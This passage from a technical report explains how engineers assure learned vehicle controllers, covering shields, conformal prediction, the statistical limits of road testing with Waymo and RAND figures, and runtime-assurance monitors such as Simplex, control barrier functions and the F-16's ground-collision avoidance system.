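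The proof depends on a model of the vehicle and on the size of the commands the vehicle can carry out. If the largest command is 0.2, the vehicle can't recover from x = 1.1, because its error grows to at least 1.32 − 0.2 = 1.12. The shield must then keep the error within 1.0. The shield's calculation also has to finish before every command, so engineers must add its worst-case time to the controller's.

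Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can hide the fact that the agent has forgotten how to behave safely. Engineers can partly address this by recording how often the shield intervenes. A rising rate suggests that learning is going wrong, and also means that the vehicle relies increasingly on the shield's model.

### Verifying again after each update

Engineers can also repeat the proof after each update, and some tools save time by reusing parts of the previous proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes two examples. IVAN starts from the division into cases that worked for the earlier network, and FANC transfers bounds between similar networks. The paper's own method reuses results when the requirement changes but the network stays the same, so it doesn't help when the network is updated.

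The earlier proof split the problem at d = 0 to show that the steering command y = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 for d between −1 and 1. If an update changes the 0.5 in the formula to 0.48, the tool can reuse that split without searching for it again, but it still has to recalculate the bounds. If the update instead multiplies the second ReLU by 0.9, y reaches 0.55 at d = 1, and the requirement no longer holds.

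Many current tools are fast enough to verify updates between missions, even without reusing earlier verification work. Learning in flight leaves much less time. The F-15's network changed its weights every 12.5 ms. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, the fastest cruise-control proof took 0.1 s, long enough for 8 of those updates, and the faster of the two complete quadrotor proofs took 33 s, long enough for about 2,600. The comparison is rough because the networks are different, but reuse would have to save a very large share of the work for proofs to keep up with the updates.

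A vehicle can instead train a copy of the network and keep using the old one until a tool has verified the copy. The controller then never uses unverified parameters, but it can't adapt faster than the tool can verify them. A proof that took 33 seconds would have finished too late for the X-15, which started to break up 17 seconds after its final oscillation began.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

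A network with frozen parameters needs a way to detect when it has left the conditions it was trained for. A common method scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

Waiting for several high scores in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and the score exceeds the threshold in 0.1% of familiar frames and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If frames are independent, the averages are:

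| High scores in a row before an alarm | Time between false alarms | Detection delay | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 2 | 28 hours | 0.6 s | 12 m |
| 3 | 3.2 years | 1.4 s | 28 m |

The braking car from the opening example has only 0.58 s for its entire reaction, so waiting for even two frames uses up all of it. Real frames also aren't independent, because a strange but harmless reflection can last several seconds. This makes false alarms far more common than in the table.

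An unfamiliar input can still be correct. The filter on the 2023 Moon lander, a simple detector of this kind, rejected correct altitude readings. Designers therefore need to plan the response to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself. Slowing down is often safer than ignoring the sensor.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to a network's output, using its errors on earlier examples. Suppose engineers measure a camera network's position error in n test situations that they didn't use for training. To cover the next error with probability 1 − α, they sort the n errors by size and take the one in position

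k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the limit q.

The proof assumes that the n old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, from smallest to largest. If there are no ties, it is no larger than q exactly when its rank is k or lower. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

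With 999 test errors and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.30 m, the next error is at most 0.30 m with a probability of at least 99%. That is within the 0.38 m the drifting vehicle can tolerate, but at ten frames a second, a 1% chance per frame means one larger error every ten seconds on average. To reduce the chance to one in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 test errors.

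The 99% is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 91% of driving takes place by day and 9% at night. Coverage of 99.9% by day and 90% at night still gives 99% overall.

A changing environment breaks exchangeability. If all the test errors come from dry roads and it starts to rain, the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If the errors follow an exponential distribution and rain doubles their typical size, the share above the old limit rises from 1% to √0.01 = 10%. Using 999 consecutive frames from a single drive causes a similar problem, because neighbouring frames are alike. Learning also breaks exchangeability, since the old errors came from a network with different parameters.

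One remedy adjusts the error limit, q, during operation. After each frame, the software adds 0.099 m to q if the error exceeded q and otherwise subtracts 0.001 m. If M of the first T errors exceed the limit, q has changed by 0.1 × (M − 0.01T) metres after T frames. As long as q stays within a fixed range, M/T must approach 1% as T grows, however the environment changes.

To make these adjustments, the vehicle must find out its true error soon after each frame, perhaps from a second sensor. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. If the error jumps from below 0.3 m to 1 m and stays there, a limit of 0.3 m takes eight frames to reach 1 m. For those 0.8 s, the stated margin is too small in every frame.

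## How much can testing show?

Engineers have proved closed-loop safety only for small networks that mostly receive exact measurements. For a car that drives through a city using camera images, most of the evidence comes from running it, on the road or in simulation, and counting the failures. A good car fails so rarely that a test often ends without a failure. That result supports a precise claim, but usually a much weaker one than people expect.

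### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a system fails each trial independently with a small probability p, it passes all n trials with probability about e^(−np), which is about 5% when np = 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore pass all n trials less than 5% of the time, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

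*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted target for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To support the target by testing alone, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

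The same bound applies to timing. FALCON, the driving network with a watchdog timer, published all 300,000 test outputs within 110.2 ms. That supports a claim that at most one output in 100,000 takes longer. At ten frames a second, 100,000 frames take 2.8 hours, so the test can't rule out an average of one late output every 2.8 hours.

### Why tests are rarely independent

Even the 2.8 hours assumes that every frame was a separate trial, but FALCON's 300,000 frames came from three runs. Suppose something fixed at start-up, such as where the program's data lands in memory, determines whether a run contains late frames. The test then has three trials, and three clean trials show only that fewer than 63% of runs are affected (because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If the conditions instead change every 1,000 frames, there are 300 trials, and up to 1% of the 1,000-frame stretches could contain late frames.

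Road testing a car on one street 1,000 times shows less about how it will behave elsewhere than testing it on 1,000 different streets. A larger fleet helps less than its size suggests, because all the cars run the same software and are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

Trials must also resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers have no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. A million miles driven without a failure in Phoenix therefore don't establish a failure rate for Boston in winter.

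### The case that testing can't reach far enough

In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers asked whether anything could shorten the 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, examines debugging, in which engineers repair a program each time it fails. A *reliability growth model* uses the pattern of past failures to predict how often the repaired program will fail.

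They applied such a model to an earlier experiment. After one repair, a program failed on 98% of inputs, and after six it failed on 0.08%. The decline was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they extended it. For a system that handles ten inputs a second and may fail in only one in a billion 10-hour missions, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. The last would appear so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

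Redundancy can improve reliability, but testing each program separately doesn't show by how much. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10⁵ hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers could check each program's rate in about four months with 100 copies. But an input that makes one program fail is often difficult for the other too. If 1% of the first program's failures coincide with a failure of the second, both fail once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred times too often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. Measuring directly how often both fail together would require as much testing as the original problem.

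Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. A stronger conclusion requires confidence in the system before the test. In one version of the formula, an observer who starts out giving the system an even chance of lasting b hours will, after t₀ hours without a failure, give it an even chance of lasting b + t₀ hours. To reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must already have given the system an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

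They also find little support for that belief in the use of a good development process. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low for an airliner.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made the corresponding calculation for cars at the research organisation RAND. American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. To make claims about a driverless car with 95% confidence, testers would need these distances:

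| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

At the distance in the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances for deaths.

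The figure in the last row is so large because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. A much safer car needs far less driving to show that it is safer. Suppose its true death rate is 80% below the human one, and it passes if at most two people die in about 580 million miles. It then has an 87% chance of passing, while a car no better than human drivers has a 5% chance. Fleets are also far larger than the 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock assumed. Their argument still holds for deaths before a car goes on sale, but it is much weaker for injuries once a large fleet is in service.

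### Making rare failures common

In simulation, engineers can use *importance sampling* to test dangerous conditions without waiting for them to arise by chance. The method makes these conditions more common than they really are, then corrects the result for the difference.

Take a faster version of the braking car, in which sensing, perception, planning and actuation each add a random delay to a fixed minimum. The car hits the obstacle if the four random delays add up to more than 200 ms. The method works as follows:

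1. Describe the real delays. Here, each follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 ms.
2. Simulate the car with longer delays, averaging 50 ms per stage. Now 43% of the runs end in a collision.
3. Give each collision a weight equal to its real probability density divided by its density in the simulation. If the four delays add up to S milliseconds, the weight is 5⁴ × e^(−0.08S). A collision with S = 200 counts as 0.00007 of a collision, and one with S = 250 as 0.0000013.
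4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including those without a collision.

The estimate converges to the true probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one collision in 312,000 encounters. This model can be solved exactly, so the speed-up follows from the variance formula. To estimate the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, ordinary simulation needs about 31 million runs and importance sampling about 1,040, which is 30,000 times fewer. At 10 seconds per run, that is 2.9 hours instead of almost ten years.

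The speed-up depends on knowing how the system fails. Suppose the planning software also freezes for 300 ms in one encounter out of 100,000, and the engineers leave that frequency unchanged because they don't suspect it matters. The freezes make the true collision risk four times as high, but there is a 1% chance that any of the 1,040 runs contains one, so the engineers would probably get a precise-looking estimate that is a quarter of the true risk.

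### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* helps find failures that nobody suspected. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other cars. It earns a reward for causing a failure and a larger one if the disturbances were likely to occur, so over many runs it learns to find the most plausible sequence of disturbances that leads to a crash.

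When the drifting vehicle is x metres from its path and its camera makes an error of e metres, its next distance from the path is 0.3x − 0.9e. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the vehicle must stay within 0.5 m of its path. If the vehicle starts on the path, a single error of 0.56 m takes it to the limit. An error of 0.15 m followed by one of 0.51 m in the same direction also takes it there, and is 3.6 times as likely. A tester who tries only single errors would miss this more likely way of reaching the limit.

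The search produces an example of a failure, which engineers can study and fix. It doesn't produce a failure rate, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no failures. But engineers can use the examples to decide which conditions to sample more often in importance sampling.

### Testing scenario by scenario

Most miles a self-driving car travels are uneventful, so engineers use *scenario-based testing* to focus on difficult situations. They divide the car's operating domain into situations, estimate how often each occurs, and test the car in each one. To calculate the overall failure rate, they multiply each situation's frequency by the chance of failure in it, then add the results.

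Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 miles. If an autonomous car passes 30,000 independent tests of this scenario, its failure rate in this scenario is below one in 10,000, so this type of accident happens less than once in 100 million miles. The car would have to drive 300 million miles to meet the same situation 30,000 times on the road.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has used human crashes as test scenarios. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in place of one of the drivers. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but a list of human crashes leaves out any mistake that only a driverless car would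 make. A scenario missing from the list doesn't count toward the result, however dangerous it is.

### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem calls this unrealistic, because nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking many precautions. The researcher prefers to ask how much the miles driven add to engineers' existing confidence.

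Suppose a new car is either good, with one fatal crash per billion miles, or bad, with 20. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the chance that it is bad depends on the starting point:

| Chance that the car is bad, before driving | After 100 million clean miles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.6% |

The driving helps in both cases, but the engineers have to justify the first column by other means. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

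### When simulation counts as evidence

All these methods depend on the simulated car failing when the real one would. Simulated sensors are a common weakness, because rendered images may lack glare, dirt on the lens or the noise of a real camera at night. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in rendered images and one in 100 in real ones. A million simulated encounters would then give a precise estimate of the miss rate, but it would be a tenth of the real rate. Engineers can check for this by staging some scenes on a test track, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the detector's errors, though the comparison covers only the scenes they stage.

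Replaying recorded sensor data avoids artificial images, but the recording doesn't change in response to what the software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, later images still come from the original car's position. Replay is therefore good for testing perception, but much less useful for testing the closed loop.

Simulators can also get the timing wrong. Many pause the simulated world while the driving software calculates, so every answer arrives instantly, even if it would take 400 ms in the car. Such a simulator would not show the swings that a one-period delay causes in the drifting vehicle. Adding a fixed delay helps but leaves out the rare long delays, which have to be measured on the vehicle's own computer.

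A *hardware-in-the-loop* test uses the vehicle's own computer. Engineers remove it from the vehicle, connect its inputs to a simulator that imitates the sensors, and feed its commands back into the simulation. The driving software runs on its real processor, with its real operating system and competing tasks, so a late command also arrives late in the simulation.

The simulator now has to meet deadlines too. If it should deliver a camera image every 33 ms and one takes 50 ms, it has added a delay that the real car wouldn't have. The test also can't run faster than real time, so one test bench provides only about 8,800 hours a year. This makes importance sampling especially valuable, but engineers can't simply make the computer's own rare slowdowns more frequent, though they can inject extra delays into the signals. The test also leaves out heat, vibration and electrical noise unless engineers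 add them. An ordinary test bench would not reproduce an electrical disturbance like the one that set off the X-15 accident.

In some applications, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the maximum allowed chance of failure for British nuclear reactor protection systems had fallen from 10⁻⁷ per demand at Sizewell B to 10⁻⁹ for a proposed new design. Engineers need 3 × 10⁹ tests without a failure to support the stricter limit. If each test took a tenth of a second, 100 computers could finish in about 35 days.

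The main doubt is then whether the test program works. It has to create realistic demands and detect every wrong response. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it misses a type of failure that occurs once in 1,000 demands. The risk of failure per demand is then at least one in 100,000, however many tests the system passes. Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit for all systems because the limit depends on what evidence engineers can collect about each one.

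### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
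| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo crash data come from reports that American regulators require, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

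The human injury crash rate also includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction doesn't explain the result.

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

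This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the company says it lacks the mileage data to compare the cars' crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

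Waymo did this analysis itself, although its methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the data. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be correct because the studies count different crashes over different periods.

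Waymo acknowledges that its record is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, 271.3 million miles would support only an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's human rate.

### The freeway pause

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Campbell (2026) adds in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

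Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides in the United States. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five areas. Potter notes that this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

These failures don't contradict the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo had excluded freeways because it had driven too few miles on them. A count of crashes would also leave out a car that enters a construction zone and leaves without hitting anything, even if it put workers in serious danger.

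A few failures can refute a claim that only a very long clean record could support, so regulators didn't need hundreds of millions of miles to reach their decision. Suppose a company claims that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction zone in 10,000. It would need 30,000 encounters without a wrong entry to support that claim. But if cars wrongly enter three zones in the first 1,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false. If encounters are independent, a fleet that met the claim would make three or more wrong entries in fewer than one in 6,000 such tests.

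### When the software changes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, because the figures for each version alone would be less certain. The need for pooling depends on the type of crash. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles and has seven injury crashes, about Waymo's average for that distance. Its true rate is then probably between 0.3 and 1.4 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 3.77. But if it has no serious-injury crashes, its true rate for those could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.21. For serious-injury crashes, the claim that the new version is safer than a human driver therefore still depends on the record of earlier versions.

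The problem is worse for *agentic* systems, which plan over many steps, use tools and keep a memory, because their behaviour can drift even between updates. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating such systems, published between 2019 and March 2026. The largest group, 105 papers, is mainly about how well the systems behave, and 97 of those present benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

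Only 14 papers deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time. "Over time" here refers mainly to drift and updates, not to deadlines. Four of those papers present benchmarks, and one tests a system in a closed loop with a physical process. One reviewer chose the papers, and a second put only ten in this category, so the exact count is uncertain, but the category was the smallest in both classifications.

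## Can a simple safety monitor protect a system whose main controller is unverified?

Neither proof nor testing can yet show that a large neural network will always drive safely through a city. But engineers may not need to show that if something simpler can take over before the network does any harm. This approach is *runtime assurance*, and its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, has four parts:

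- The main controller does the work. It can be a neural network, a language model or a person, and nobody has verified it.
- The fallback controller is simpler and less capable (it may do nothing but brake), and engineers have verified it.
- The monitor checks, many times a second, whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe.
- The switch gives control to the fallback before that stops being true.

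If the fallback, monitor and switch all work, the vehicle stays safe whatever the main controller does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can therefore change the main controller without repeating the safety proof. (This is a different Hobbs from the one who studied late control jobs.)

### The last moment to switch

The F-15 that tested a neural network in flight had a monitor of this kind. In one simulation, the monitor switched when the aircraft reached a limit, but momentum carried the aircraft far past it. A monitor therefore has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't crashed yet but certainly will.

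What matters is whether the vehicle can still recover, which de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, turn into a precise condition. They look for a set C of safe states such that

for every state in C, at least one command is certain to leave the vehicle in C at the next check.

If the main controller's command has this property, the monitor passes it on. Otherwise, the monitor substitutes a command that does. As a result, a vehicle that starts in C never leaves it.

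Take the braking car again, which needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s at 6 m/s². Suppose the monitor checks the distance to the obstacle every 50 ms and the switch to braking takes another 50 ms. The car covers 1 m between checks and 1 m during the switch, so the monitor must switch at any check where the distance is

33.3 + 20 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 35.3 m or less.

If the monitor finds the car at 35.4 m and does nothing, the car is at 34.4 m at the next check and starts braking at 33.4 m, which is just enough distance to stop.

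A slower monitor has to switch earlier. It also lowers the speed at which the car can drive at all, because the car must be able to stop within the 45 m that its sensors can see:

| Time between checks | Switching distance at 20 m/s | Top speed with 45 m of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 35.3 m | 22.6 m/s |
| 500 ms | 44.3 m | 20.2 m/s |
| 1 s | 54.3 m | 17.8 m/s |

These figures assume that the car doesn't speed up before the brakes act, but the main controller is unverified and might accelerate until then. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for 100 ms raises the switching distance from 35.3 to 36.4 m. A 50 ms switch is also optimistic, because the car's time budget allowed 120 ms for the camera and 270 ms for actuation. With those delays, the monitor has to switch at 42.1 m, less than 3 m after the obstacle comes into view.

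### Predicting what the fallback would do

For a car on a straight road, a formula gives the safe region. For most vehicles no such formula exists, but the monitor can calculate during operation whether a particular state is safe:

1. Predict where the main controller's command would take the vehicle by the next check.
2. Simulate the fallback from there.
3. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state the vehicle can keep up indefinitely, such as standing still, pass the command on.
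4. Otherwise, apply the fallback now.

The monitor protects the vehicle by letting it enter a state only after finding a safe escape path from that state. Hobbs and colleagues explain that even the software that plans these paths can be unverified. If it fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

When the model is uncertain, the monitor needs the reachable set, which contains every state the fallback could lead to, rather than a single simulated path. For example, if the brakes deliver anything between 5 and 7 m/s², the car stops after 28.6 to 40 m, and the monitor has to allow for 40 m. Calculating the reachable set accurately can take too long for a small computer, but a cruder calculation makes the set too large, so the monitor switches to the fallback when it doesn't need to.

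In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation at the design stage. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and its fallback is a simple path-following program with two settings. For each range of path curvature, they calculate in advance the region of states from which the fallback can recover. During the drive, the monitor only looks up the regions for the bends just ahead and checks that the robot's state is in all of them.

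A monitor that always assumes a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², limits the car to 18.6 m/s. A monitor that receives reports on the road's condition can allow 22.6 m/s when the road is dry, but it then depends on those reports being correct.

On the physical robot, the monitor protected a main controller that had learned by imitating examples. Each check took 0.028 ms on average, and the slowest took 4.13 ms, which is about 150 times the average but less than a tenth of the control period. The 4.13 ms is only the longest time measured, so a check could take longer.

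### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the main controller's command completely. A *control barrier function* lets the monitor adjust the command instead. Engineers choose a function h of the vehicle's state x that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The monitor then permits only commands u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) + α·h(x) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the command and α is a positive number. Deep inside the safe region, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all, and the vehicle can't cross.

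For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and u the acceleration (negative for braking). A suitable function is the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/12. Since d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate u,

ḣ = −v − vu/6,

and the inequality becomes

u ≤ −6 + 6αh/v.

The limit is never below −6 as long as h isn't negative, so the brakes can always meet it. At 20 m/s, the highest permitted accelerations in m/s² are:

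| Distance to obstacle | h | With α = 1 per second | With α = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2.0 | +34.0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1.0 | +19.0 |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| 35.3 m | 2.0 m | −5.4 | −3.0 |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

A small α makes the car slow down early and gently, while a large one leaves it alone for longer and then brakes hard.

The filter sends the permitted command closest to the one it received:

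choose u to minimise (u − u_main)², subject to the inequality and the limits of the vehicle.

At 50 m, with α equal to 1, the filter changes the main controller's command from +1 to −1 but would leave a command of −2 unchanged.

Finding h is the hard part. The obvious choice, h = d, doesn't work because d changes at the rate −v whatever the command, so the inequality doesn't limit u. The proof also assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, so a filter that runs every 50 ms needs an extra margin, as the Simplex monitor does. The minimisation is quick when the command enters the vehicle's equations linearly, as it does here. Jäger and colleagues warn that for other vehicles, the time it takes may be difficult to bound.

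They also object that barrier filters make commands flicker near the edge of the safe region. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, see smooth commands as the main advantage of such filters and flicker as a weakness of Simplex. The car example favors Hobbs and colleagues. With α = 1, a measurement error of 0.5 m at 20 m/s shifts the filter's limit by only 0.15 m/s². At the Simplex threshold, the same error can switch the response between no intervention and full braking. However, a larger α makes the filter more sensitive to noise.

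A Simplex monitor can avoid switching rapidly between controllers by waiting before it gives control back. After 50 ms of full braking from 35.3 m, the car is at 34.3 m and 19.7 m/s, just inside the safe region again. If the monitor returned control immediately, the car would alternate between driving on and full braking. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is back in a smaller region around its path.

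### When the main controller is late

A monitor that checks commands can't help if no command arrives. De Niza and colleagues therefore reserve a little processor time at the end of each task's budget. If the task uses up the rest without finishing, the operating system pauses it and runs a short, verified program that sends a safe command, such as "hover". FALCON's watchdog instead publishes an old map and leaves the decision to other software.

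One test used a small drone inside a virtual fence, with a person at a game controller as the unpredictable main controller. The safety monitor checked each command with a general-purpose solver. Because there was no guarantee of how long the solver would take, the monitor itself needed a time limit. When the solver took too long, a timer made the drone hover before it could leave the fenced area.

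*The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) applies the Simplex condition to the computation instead of the vehicle. Each stage of a task can use one of several programs, some of them learned. Each program has a WCET and a score for the quality of its result, but the exact score is unknown until the program has run. The scores across the stages must add up to a required total.

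Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, give a two-stage example that has to earn 10 points:

| Stage | Program | Guaranteed points | Typical points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | Fast | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | Thorough | 7 | 7 | 50 |
| 2 | Quick | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The best fixed plan is to run the slow program and then the quick one, which always earns 10 points and takes 50 units of time. The alternative is to run the fast program first. It usually earns 6 points, so the quick program can earn the other 4, and the task finishes in 30 units. If the fast program earns only 4 points, the slow program has to run next, and the task takes 60 units.

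Before each stage, the scheduler checks that the points a program guarantees, plus the most that the remaining stages can guarantee, cover the points still needed. Here 4 + 7 = 11, so the fast program is safe. If the thorough program guaranteed only 5 points, the sum would be 9, which is too few, and the scheduler would have to start with the thorough program. Engineers calculate the best choices in advance and store them in a table, so choosing takes almost no time during operation.

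The method guarantees the points but doesn't guarantee meeting a chosen deadline. Its worst-case time is 60, compared with 50 for the fixed plan, so a task with a deadline of 55 can't use this schedule. Without such a deadline, trying the fast program first saves time on average if it earns its typical 6 points in more than a third of runs.

The scheme's weakness is its reliance on the guaranteed 4 points. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining such a lower bound for a learned program is a major "ask", and they see no way to avoid this requirement. If the bound is zero, the check gives 0 + 7 = 7, and the scheduler may never use the fast program.

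### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The best flight evidence for a monitor and fallback comes from the F-16 fighter, where the unverified main controller is the pilot. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain on a stored map, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

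In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Before the US Air Force had the system, its F-16s had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a pilot flew into the ground, and 24 people died, according to an Air Force statement reposted by DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such accidents. The system was still in service in March 2026, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the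 life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. If these were independent trials, they would support a failure rate below about one in 560. That limit is far looser than airliner standards allow, but a system that sometimes fails is still very valuable when the alternative is a crash.

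One objection to safety monitors is that needless switching ruins the mission, and this was the central design problem for Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

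This reply works well for the F-16 because the ground doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and climbing is nearly always a safe fallback. A car among pedestrians has none of these advantages, so its monitor needs wider margins and will intervene more often.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

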